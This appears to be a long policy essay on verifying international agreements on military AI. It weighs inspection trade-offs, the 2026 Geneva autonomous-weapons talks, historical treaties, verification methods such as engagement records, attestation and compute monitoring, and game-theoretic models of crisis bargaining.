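AI is not one of the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe predict that it will fall in the dead zone. Their two variables fit some kinds of military AI better than others.

Vaynman and Volpe judge that military and civilian drones have been hard to distinguish since 2006, when cheap commercial models began to resemble military ones. Image-recognition software makes this harder, since a program that tracks lorries for a traffic survey can do much the same for an attack. A large drone with missiles under its wings is still easy to tell from a civilian one. But to check a promise that a human will approve attacks, an inspector would have to tell one military system from another, and Vaynman and Volpe's measure of distinguishability covers only the difference between military and civilian uses.

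A decision-support system for targeting fits the dead zone almost perfectly. It runs on ordinary servers and may use a commercial model. An inspector who saw the intercepted calls among its inputs could work out which of the rival's telephones the army was tapping, and the army would accept few agreements that carried that risk.

The command-planning model is harder to place. From outside, it looks like any other language model, so distinguishability is very low. If officers throughout the armed forces use it, integration is high and it belongs in the dead zone too. But a version that advises only on nuclear options has a narrow use, like a reactor, so under the theory inspections would have a reasonable chance of working. In practice, a nuclear power would be very unlikely to let a rival examine the model, because it might contain the country's nuclear plans. Coe and Vaynman's broader focus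 on what other secrets an inspection could expose explains this case better.

### Three inspections or seven

For any given amount of access, governments have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

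Science could inform the choice between three and seven inspections, but not settle it. Suppose instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year, five of them caused by secret tests, and inspectors picked sites at random. Three inspections would find at least one test about 28 per cent of the time, and seven about 55 per cent. Real inspectors would do better because they would pick the most suspicious sites. Seismologists can improve these estimates, but a government has to decide whether a 28 per cent chance of exposure would deter Moscow and, if not, how much risk to accept.

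Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Opponents of a test ban could point out that a state might muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but it depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and digging the cavity might give the cheater away. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating easy and treated any remaining chance of it as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the science alone did not determine how much proof either side demanded.

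Coe and Vaynman reject the view that domestic politics is the more basic obstacle. They argue that hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off usually prevents the inspections that would satisfy them. This argument is plausible for many Cold War negotiations, but it assumes that some level of inspection would satisfy the hawks, when opponents who dislike the agreement for other reasons can always ask for more inspections.

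The later history of the test ban suggests that better verification is not enough. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods, many of which went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty has a worldwide network of monitoring stations, but it has never entered into force because several of the states that must ratify it first have not done so.

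### How the problems feed one another

Daley argues that with AI these difficulties form a loop. A state that fears espionage restricts what monitors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter verification. This requires more access, which makes the first state more afraid of espionage.

His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any AI training run above a certain amount of computation. Monitors would compare chip records with other evidence to learn how many chips a site has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. They could also learn from the same records how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in an emergency.

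Better AI would help monitors find violations, but it would also help them infer sensitive information from data that look harmless. An inspected state has to consider what a rival might use future AI to learn from the records handed over today. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, domestic critics raise the minimum transparency τ̲, while better analysis can lower the maximum safe openness τ̄ₒ. Better monitoring can therefore leave less room for agreement.

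Daley gives no case in which the whole loop occurred, and it need not continue indefinitely. Coe and Vaynman describe two rounds of negotiations on what became the INF Treaty, between which the two governments went from seeing the trade-off as severe to seeing it as mild. Neutron detectors at Soviet missile bases gave inspectors the fact they needed and little else. Daley wants a similar method for AI that also lets the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept, but he concedes that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile government. His example, the largest training runs, is also easier to monitor than most military AI, such as a drone's image-recognition model, because those runs need huge data centres.

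Daley assumes that both governments want an agreement. He accepts that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead in AI would have little reason to join.

### The Geneva talks of 2026

The most advanced negotiations on any kind of military AI take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as those with indiscriminate effects. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement.

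The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) had no provisions for verification, such as inspections, mandatory declarations or a body to judge complaints. Under the draft, each state would review the legality of its own weapons, test them, train its operators and investigate incidents itself. The draft encouraged states to share their legal review practices, but only voluntarily and with allowance for national security and commercial secrets.

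By the following summer, the draft also required weapons to be predictable and reliable. In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called such requirements essential to meaningful human control. In an early September statement, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep the provisions requiring autonomous weapons to be "predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable".

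The group's final report dropped all four words. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States". The final report also dropped references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons, but kept the principle that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

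Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but a Washington Post investigation reached a similar conclusion. According to a summary by the news agency IANS, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the group's report in private on the final day. Citing documents and three people familiar with the discussions, the Post reported that the two delegations had removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" and a requirement for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. Neither government responded to the Post's questions. The group adopted the weakened report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a later preparatory meeting.

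The reasons governments gave had little to do with verification. The United States argued that international humanitarian law already governs how states fight, and preferred something closer to guidelines than a binding treaty, according to the Reuters report *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Russia, India and Turkey supported that position. A senior diplomat told Reuters that the American position had hardened over the previous six months.

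Turkey's representative gave a longer explanation, recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript. The representative opposed using the group's work as a basis for a binding agreement and said that the references to human control created no new legal standards. The representative also said that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. This is the fear of disclosure that Coe and Vaynman describe, but Turkey listed it with several other objections, and the December draft had contained no request to share code.

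The deleted words did not concern verification either. A requirement that a weapon be predictable and reliable obliges its owner to understand it well enough to use it lawfully, but a rival could not have confirmed that the owner had complied. Deleting the words therefore made no practical difference to what one state could check about another, though traceable systems might have left records for a later investigation.

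In October a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes an ICRC statement that 163 states supported the call. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* reports that the full Assembly adopted a resolution on the same subject in December 2024, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. The earlier resolution only set up informal consultations, so the two votes are not directly comparable.

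The convention's members met again in Geneva from 16 November for their five-yearly review conference. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the path to a binding agreement was "still open".

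### Is political will the real obstacle?

Campaigners think the problem in Geneva is political. Before the November conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots argued that a decade of discussion had already identified the elements of a treaty. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), an official of the organisation blamed years of stalemate largely on states that used the consensus rule to block progress. The political scientist Weisiger (2024) argues more generally, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, that analysts need to ask why adversaries would negotiate at all before they ask how to enforce an agreement.

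A government may refuse to sign a treaty because it expects to gain more from the weapons than from a limit on them, because it thinks existing law is sufficient, or because it fears that rivals would cheat. A lack of "political will" explains little by itself, since it only restates the refusal. If fear of cheating matters most, poor verification is the cause of the missing will and the two explanations are the same.

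Judging by its reported behaviour in Geneva in 2026, the United States does not seem to have been mainly worried about cheating. It resisted binding rules and objected to provisions in a non-binding text, but its reported objections did not include a demand for stronger checks on Russia or China. In the 1960s, when it wanted agreements on nuclear tests and missiles, it demanded inspections to make them safe.

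This evidence is limited because diplomats may not ask for inspections they consider hopeless, and governments do not always state their real reasons. Historians can read what American officials privately thought in 1978 about verifying an anti-satellite ban, but the equivalent papers for 2026 will probably stay secret for decades. Better verification might also change a government's mind about a treaty it now rejects on other grounds. Still, the known record suggests that solving the verification problem would not by itself have produced a treaty in November.

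The willing majority could adopt a treaty without the others, as states did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine treaty. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons might influence armies outside it, but it would not limit the rival programmes that the major powers fear most.

### Treaties without inspectors

States have often limited weapons without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe list eight kinds of easily distinguished weapon, including warships, machine guns and lasers, for which states relied entirely on their own intelligence. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships and had no inspectors, because heavy guns and armour made a battleship hard to disguise. According to a 1966 American report, a Soviet programme to put bombs in orbit would be "extremely difficult to conceal", and the Outer Space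 Treaty followed a year later. Each side could verify these agreements by collecting its own evidence.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer parallel to military AI. It bans developing and producing biological weapons, but as Daley notes, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent. Satellite images cannot show which one it is making. The convention has no standing verification system. Governments later tried to negotiate one and failed, partly over commercial secrets, research on defences against biological attack, and export controls.

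The Biological Weapons Convention shows that states can ban a whole class of weapons without being able to verify the ban. The United States probably accepted this partly because it thought it was giving up little. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the country had a large nuclear arsenal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states have little temptation to cheat when a weapon has little value, so an agreement needs less monitoring.

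Soviet leaders did not share that view. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a violation, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Iraq, which joined the convention in 1991, concealed most of its own biological programme for years afterwards. Coe and Vaynman report that a defector, Saddam's son-in-law, exposed this programme too after falling out with the family.

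Most members are not known to have cheated, and the convention may have discouraged some of them from starting programmes. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as moderate support for their theory, because its lack of verification made it a flawed agreement. That is a fair judgement of how the convention worked, but it also means that the theory can be made to fit a treaty in the dead zone as easily as the absence of one.

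The convention is a discouraging precedent for military AI. Few major powers now think they could do without AI weapons, so they would be much more tempted to break a limit on AI capabilities than the Americans thought states would be to break the ban on biological weapons in 1972. Restrictions on use may be more realistic. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is easier to observe than production. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a similar approach to AI, in which states would watch each other's actions rather than inspect each other's software. They accept that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

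Detecting the use of an autonomous weapon would be harder than detecting poison gas, because outsiders can see the results of a strike but rarely whether the weapon or an officer chose the target. The evidence would usually be in the attacker's own records, and under the December 2025 draft the attacker would also conduct the investigation. Soviet officials likewise produced their own explanation of the deaths in Sverdlovsk, and they blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade.

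## Which verification methods have been proposed, and what would each prove?

Most methods that researchers have proposed for military AI are designed to provide evidence of a state's compliance without revealing its other secrets. To compare them, suppose that the two states in the earlier example require human approval for every strike by one class of drone, a propeller-driven aircraft that carries two missiles and receives its orders by radio.

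### Inspecting only the parts that fire

Mittelsteadt proposes a way to inspect a drone without reading all its software, even though a forbidden program could hide anywhere in it. He treats the drone as a collection of subsystems, such as navigation, communications and weapon release. Inspectors need to read only the subsystems that AI must not control, which he calls "verification zones". The rest, including the operating system, can stay closed in "quarantine zones", as long as inspectors assume that any closed subsystem may contain AI.

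The inspectors then trace where the weapon-release subsystem gets its instructions. The drone fails the inspection if a command to fire can reach that subsystem from a closed one, because AI might have sent it. It passes if such commands can come only from an open subsystem that relays the operator's decisions. Designers can separate open and closed subsystems by leaving out any physical connection between them or by sending every instruction through a checkpoint, a short program that blocks forbidden ones. A checkpoint might let an AI navigation system pass coordinates to the missile but not order a launch.

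Inspecting the open zones reveals little beyond how the drone releases its weapons, provided that the owner puts no secret technology in them. Mittelsteadt accepts that this openness carries some cybersecurity risk, because an enemy who has studied the checkpoint knows better what to attack.

In the drone example, the inspectors might trace every firing command to the aircraft's radio receiver, but software at the ground station could be sending those commands without a human involved. The operator's console therefore needs a verification zone as well. Even then, the finding covers only the equipment the inspectors examined, on the day they examined it.

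Verification zones exist only as a design. The subsystems of existing drones are often too interconnected to separate easily, so Mittelsteadt expects states to introduce the zones gradually as they build new systems. Inspectors could instead do a simpler check for AI chips connected to the weapon-release system. Mittelsteadt recommends this only as a first pass, because ordinary processors can also run AI and may be fast enough for a small drone.

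### Sealed records of each strike

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) think it virtually impossible to verify that a drone has no autonomous mode, because turning one on "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They propose checking after an attack whether a human ordered it.

For each attack, the operator's console would save the video and data on the screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. A separate "glass box", whose design is open to everyone, would store only the time and a hash of the record. A hash is a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from a file. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common function reduces the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters.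 Changing one letter would give a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text.

The console would send the hash and time to a second glass box on the drone, which would separately record when the weapon fired. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes periodically. If a strike were later disputed, the state would hand over its record and the organisation would hash it again. A match would show that nobody had altered the record since the attack. The recorded times would also have to show that the command came before the shot.

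*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adds that the organisation could wait some months, until the record no longer matters to the fighting. It could choose strikes at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as those where a drone reacted too fast for a human or a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could control. A drone that destroys itself in the attack would send its data to the console beforehand. But jamming often cuts the link to such drones shortly before impact, and this is also when an army has most reason to let them choose targets themselves.

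Random selection is valuable because it does not require one state to accuse another, which states may not want to do. AMC Insights (2026), a policy brief from Uppsala University, notes that states have tended not to demand special inspections when the suspected violator has a great-power patron. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes in a month, 50 of them without approval, and the organisation examines 60 records at random. If a record always reveals a missing approval, the chance of finding at least one is about 96 per cent. If only five strikes lacked approval, the chance is about 27 per cent. Random checks would therefore be much better at catching a change of policy than an occasional lapse.

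The scheme stores each hash with its time, so anyone who stole the hashes would learn how many attacks the army had ordered and when, although Gubrud and Altmann say a thief would get only "strings of gibberish". The full records reveal much more, including how well the operator could see.

A hash cannot show that the original record was true. An army could let software issue the commands while a camera filmed a soldier at the controls, and Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove who gave a command. An unregistered drone would leave no record. To detect such drones, they rely on inspections and national intelligence in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, and expect these to reveal any programme large enough to be a strategic threat.

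The equipment should not be expensive, because armed forces already routinely record remote-controlled attacks and would mainly need to add the hashing and the glass boxes. Eleven years after the original proposal, Altmann still listed trials in simulations and a systematic study of cheating as work to be done.

### Attestation that the approved software is running

Attestation is a tamper-resistant record, usually cryptographic, showing which software ran on which hardware. It could extend an inspection of one drone to the whole fleet. Inspectors would approve a version of the software and keep its hash. Each drone would carry a security chip with its own secret key. To check a drone, the inspectors would send it a random number, and the chip would hash the installed software and sign the hash and the number together. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number shows that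 the reply is new. If the hash matches the one the inspectors kept, the drone has the approved software, and they don't need to see the code again.

Mittelsteadt suggests a device that periodically hashes a system's code and broadcasts the result. In a war, the broadcast could reveal a drone's position, so armies would probably accept checks only at their bases, which would leave the code unchecked during flight.

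Legitimate updates are also a difficulty because any change to the software changes the hash. Inspectors cannot tell from the new hash whether the owner has fixed a bug or removed the need for human approval. Lamberth and Scharre warn that a routine update just before a conflict could look like a violation. They suggest storing the compliant code in hardware that nobody can rewrite. If states did this only for the checkpoint in front of the weapon-release system, they could still update everything else.

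Both sides also have to trust the chip. Phones and cloud servers already use attestation, but their chips mostly have to resist thieves and hackers. A drone's chip would have to resist the inspected state, which owns the drone and may have a national laboratory and several years to extract the key. That state may also fear that a foreign chip is spying on it. Nuclear inspectors have not fully solved this problem even for much simpler equipment. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), inspectors under New START mainly checked that their neutron counters responded to a known source, and did little or no testing for tampering with the software inside.

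An external sensor could avoid the need for a chip in the drone's electronics. Computers give off faint radio emissions as they run, and Mittelsteadt proposes a sensor that learns a drone's normal pattern and reports any change. Researchers funded by the Pentagon detected malware this way more than 99 per cent of the time. But ageing circuits, power lines and jamming can also change the emissions, and Mittelsteadt gives no false-alarm rate. If 1 per cent of daily checks produced a false alarm, a fleet of 500 drones would produce five a day.

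Some researchers want to build verification into AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adapting devices meant for data centres to drones. It acknowledges that if the devices only report compliance, a state could stop the reports and break its commitment at any time. The arrangement might still last if both sides wanted verification and each could respond in kind. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a stronger version, in which the chip would block forbidden work. Few armies would probably accept a weapon that a treaty device could prevent from firing.

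These proposals are not yet ready for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorted 20 mechanisms by feasibility and found that the ones most needed for treaties are still in research and development. It also placed attestation robust enough for governance in that category.

### What would remain unproved about the drones?

Suppose an operator sees a lorry on the screen and approves an attack, and the drone fires a missile. Verification zones would prove that, in the drones and consoles inspectors had examined, only the operator's controls could release a missile. Attestation would prove that this drone had the approved software when it last responded to a check. The engagement record would prove that a command came before the shot and show what the operator could see.

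An army that wanted to skip human approval would find it hard to defeat all three. It would have to bypass the checkpoint without changing the software's hash, then forge a convincing record of the approval. Building a second, unregistered fleet would probably be easier, and the rival would need satellites or spies to find it.

A more basic gap is that the meaning of "approve" is unclear. Gubrud and Altmann found this problem in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which required an operator to "select" targets without making clear what selecting involved. The operator might have to move a cursor over each target or only say "Go". If engagement records showed that one operator had approved 40 targets in two minutes, or one every three seconds, few people would call it careful judgement, and a treaty could set a minimum time for each approval. But an operator could still wait 30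 seconds and then accept whatever the software recommended. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to judge targets without relying on machine assessment or even on preprocessed data, which, taken literally, would rule out most digital video.

The drone could also pass all three checks and still hit the wrong lorry after losing sight of the right one. Its stored data might reveal the mistake, but only if the agreement required video recorded after the approval. The rival would not learn how often such mistakes happen, and neither would the owner without its own tests.

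### Monitoring the computing power used for training

Compute monitoring applies long before a weapon enters service. It could check a promise to declare training runs above a threshold, like the one in Daley's example. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that the method is appealing because computing power is measurable and only a few companies have enough of it to matter.

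*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace of which calculations its chips had done, so counting chips would not be enough. Several newer designs therefore record the data that enters and leaves. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, all traffic from the owner's computers passes through a device that stores cryptographic fingerprints of the encrypted data. The verifier periodically picks an output at random, and the owner has to show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it well. A secret project would have to get its results out of the building, and it has little room to do so if permitted work accounts for almost all the data that leaves.

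*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is about designing the recording device so that neither side has to rely on a processor the other might have compromised. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that states could quickly add to existing data centres.

Checking a calculation by repeating it is difficult because rounding can make AI chips give slightly different answers each time. An owner could blame a suspicious mismatch on this noise, or hide messages in it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports removing the noise by holding the relevant conditions fixed, and correctly predicting the exact outputs of language models on four types of Nvidia chip from different generations. The check then has a pass-or-fail result. This applies to running a trained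 model, not training one.

Electricity use is a cruder guide. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that a power reading and a check on numerical precision still leave some ambiguity about undeclared work. The verifier can reduce this ambiguity by rerunning the declared work on its own hardware.

Zero-knowledge proofs would disclose much less. They let a state prove mathematically that a calculation followed agreed rules while keeping the data and the model secret. The main obstacle has been the amount of computation they need. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimated this for 14 model configurations with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters, by adding up the times of individual operations on synthetic data rather than by proving a complete training run. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that proofs for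 the largest models could add less than 10 per cent to the cost of training and be ready in about three years. It also lists 13 open problems.

A state could evade all these checks by training at an undeclared site, or perhaps by using chips the agreement does not cover. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) does not analyse consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors, and leaves open whether they could be used to violate an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, some based on chips or attached devices and others on people, such as whistleblowers. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attack. The human layers may be the most useful against hidden sites, since defectors exposed the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes. At declared sites, the records could still reveal a country's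 research habits, which is the concern behind Daley's feedback loop.

### Why training compute is a weak proxy

Compute monitoring would tell a rival almost nothing about the drone's image-recognition model. Suppose the model needs 100 billion calculations to process one picture. Learning from a picture takes about three times as many, because the training program also has to work out how to adjust the weights. If the army trains the model on a million pictures and goes through them 100 times, the total is

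3 × 10^11 × 10^6 × 100 = 3 × 10^19 calculations.

One Nvidia H100 could complete the training run in about a day at a third of its peak speed. A treaty threshold of 10^25 calculations would be more than 300,000 times higher than the run's total. A threshold low enough to cover the run would also cover a huge number of civilian projects.

Even for larger models, an army may not need a big training run, because it can download a model such as DeepSeek's and train it a little further on military documents. Daley points out that reasoning models can also gain new capabilities without a new training run, by doing more computation when they answer. Better algorithms let a state reach the same capability with less computing, so a computing threshold that works when states sign a treaty may be too high a few years later. States could try to limit the research behind such improvements, and *Verifying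 Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, but research is much harder to detect than a data centre.

Daley treats training compute as a warning sign rather than a measure of capability. The warning has to come early, because once a state has trained and copied a forbidden model, detection comes too late to stop it.

### Testing declared models together

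States could also agree directly on what a model may do. They might promise that their targeting software will not mark ambulances as targets, or that their planning models will not recommend nuclear use in certain scenarios. In a joint test, the owner would declare a model and hand over a hash of its weights. The other state would choose the test cases, and the owner would run them and share the outputs.

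The owner would also have to show that the answers came from the declared model and not a better-behaved substitute. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs that do this for a single answer. Other zero-knowledge proofs can show that a declared model reached a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose, and the computation required does not depend on how long the training took. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of model evaluations as a separate policy goal.

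These tests could expose secrets on both sides. The tester learns how good the model is, and the owner learns from the test cases what the tester worries about. If the tester used photographs of its own camouflaged missile launchers to find out whether the model could spot them, it would give its rival excellent training data.

An AI auditor might keep more of this secret. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes having a language model examine software inside a sealed computing environment. The model answers questions about the code, such as whether it implements a particular algorithm, and signs its findings without releasing the code. A limit on the number of questions keeps the leak to about 80 bits per session, but it does not limit how valuable the leaked information is. Since 49 bits are enough to identify any single square metre of the Earth's surface, one session could leak the exact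 position of a command post.

Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced information leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but cautions that this does not establish the same protection for a whole treaty, because a hostile state could ask many questions and combine the answers with other intelligence. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines gaps in the assumptions behind cryptographic checks on models. A mathematically sound proof can still mislead inspectors if those assumptions fail in practice.

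Even an authentic test covers only the cases the tester thought of. The owner can also pass the test and then field a different model, so joint testing would need attestation to show that the model in service is the one that was tested.

### Limiting what outsiders can see

Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could limit features that are easy to observe and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance or payload, rather than restrict software. States that feared swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missile, not only those that carried nuclear warheads.

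The two states in the example could agree to keep no more than 200 of the two-missile drones each, and none within 100 kilometres of their border. Satellites and base inspections could provide much of the evidence that each side was complying, but they would not show whether a human approves strikes. The cap would still limit the damage if one side secretly dropped the requirement for human approval, since its declared fleet could fire at most 400 missiles before reloading.

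Verifying such limits reveals relatively little, mostly the number and location of weapons that a rival may already be watching. A state could cheat by hiding extra drones or arming civilian ones, or get around a border zone by moving its drones forward at night. This method has the longest record of use. Altmann cites the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and combat aircraft and included inspections.

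The drawback is that states must give up weapons they consider legitimate to limit the ones they fear. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the best option for security and verification, but considers it out of reach because around 40 countries already have armed drones. This approach also doesn't work for decision-support systems or planning models, which have no size or range that a rival could measure.

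| Method | What it could show | What else it reveals | How a violation could escape | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification zones | Closed subsystems cannot order the inspected drone to fire | How weapon release works | Automated approval at the console; later changes | Paper design; needs new drones |
| Engagement records | A command came before a particular shot | Time of each strike; later, the operator's view | Staged records; unregistered drones | Familiar components; cheating little studied |
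| Attestation | A registered drone has the approved software | Timing of updates | Tampering with the chip; refusing to report | Common in civilian devices; unproven against a hostile owner |
| Compute monitoring | Declared data centres did only permitted work | Research habits and computing capacity | Hidden sites; small models; gains after training | Parts tested in laboratories |
| Joint model testing | A declared model behaved as promised in the chosen cases | The model's strengths; the tester's concerns | Untested cases; a different model in service | Early research on private proofs |
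| Limits on visible features | Numbers, types and locations at known sites | Where forces are based | Hidden stocks; converted civilian drones | Long used for other weapons |

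## How could not knowing a rival's AI make a crisis more dangerous?

A government could verify every promise a rival makes about its drones and still not know how well the rival's targeting software works. In a crisis, that ignorance could lead to war. The government might demand too much from a rival it underestimates, or fear that the rival can destroy its own nuclear forces. It might set off an automatic response it did not know about, or attack an AI programme whose progress it cannot judge. Better information would remove some of these dangers, but not all.

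### Bargaining with a rival of unknown strength

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agreed on how a war would probably end could both do better by settling on similar terms without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) offers explanations for why governments sometimes fail to settle. One is that each government knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reasons to misrepresent them.

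Suppose states A and B dispute a piece of territory, and B has a new AI targeting system. B would win a war with probability 0.7 if the system works and 0.5 if it does not. War would cost each side a tenth of the territory's value. Only B knows whether the system works. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

B can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the territory's value from fighting if its AI works, and 0.4 if it does not. A can offer 0.6, which B will accept either way, and keep 0.4. Or A can offer only 0.4. B will accept that if its AI does not work, and A will keep 0.6. If the AI works, B will fight, and A can expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

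Compared with the generous offer, the low one gains A 0.2 if the AI does not work and loses it 0.2 if it does. Let q be the probability that the AI works. A gambles on the low offer when

(1 − q)(0.7 − 0.5) > q(0.1 + 0.1)

which means when q is below 0.5. At q = 0.3, A makes the low offer and the result is war with probability 0.3. If A knew whether the AI worked, it would offer exactly enough each time and there would be no war.

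The danger can drop suddenly when A rates B's AI only slightly more highly. At q = 0.49, A still gambles and the chance of war is 49 per cent, but at q = 0.51, A makes the generous offer and the chance falls to zero.

These numbers are illustrative and depend on strong assumptions. Each state acts as a single rational decision-maker, A cares only about its average result, and A cannot improve its offer after B refuses. The states can also divide the territory in any proportion. Fearon defends that last assumption on the grounds that governments can usually add payments or concessions on other issues. In his proof, A is unsure about B's costs of fighting rather than its strength, but the gamble is similar. Gartzke's reply to Fearon, *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that such conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is rather like explaining why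 a coin came up heads.

B cannot solve the problem by telling A that its AI works, because B would benefit from raising A's offer from 0.4 to 0.6 even if the claim were false. B could back up the claim by doing something a weaker state would not risk, such as mobilising its army, but this might start the war.

Fearon finds a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, and made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. If Japan had announced that its chances were better than Russia thought, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and revealing how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

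So far we have assumed that B knows whether its own AI works, which may overstate what B knows. If neither side knows and both put the probability that it works at 0.3, they agree that B would win a war with probability 0.56. A offers 0.46 and B accepts, so in this model uncertainty that both sides share does not lead to war.

Overconfidence can also lead to war. Suppose B's generals trust a poorly tested system and put their chance of winning at 0.8, while A thinks it is 0.5. B will not accept less than 0.7 of the territory, and A will not accept less than 0.4, so no division satisfies both. This happens whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs of war, which is 1.2 here. Better testing by B might prevent this war even if A learned nothing new.

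Fearon suspects that errors of judgement like this may cause more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. If secrets were often decisive, leaders who met unexpectedly firm resistance should have concluded that the enemy was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often changed their minds about an enemy's willingness to fight. This is a reason to doubt that hidden AI capabilities would cause wars in quite the way the example describes.

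### Fear for the ability to retaliate

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States protect it by hiding missiles on submarines and on lorries that move around the countryside. AI could make both easier to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how drones might watch the lorries while software combines their pictures with other intelligence almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines passing through.

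Fearon's work also shows why this could cause a war. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if it attacks first, and p_s its chance if B does. If c_A and c_B are the costs of war, no peaceful division is stable when

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

Suppose that whichever side strikes first wins with probability 0.65, and that war again costs each side 0.1. Each side could then expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, and would need at least that much to stay at peace. Their shares would have to total at least 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide. Both would prefer a peaceful settlement to war, but neither could trust the other to keep it.

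A mistaken estimate of these probabilities is enough to give B a reason to fire early. A may also attack because it overestimates its own software, a mistake that only A's own testing would correct.

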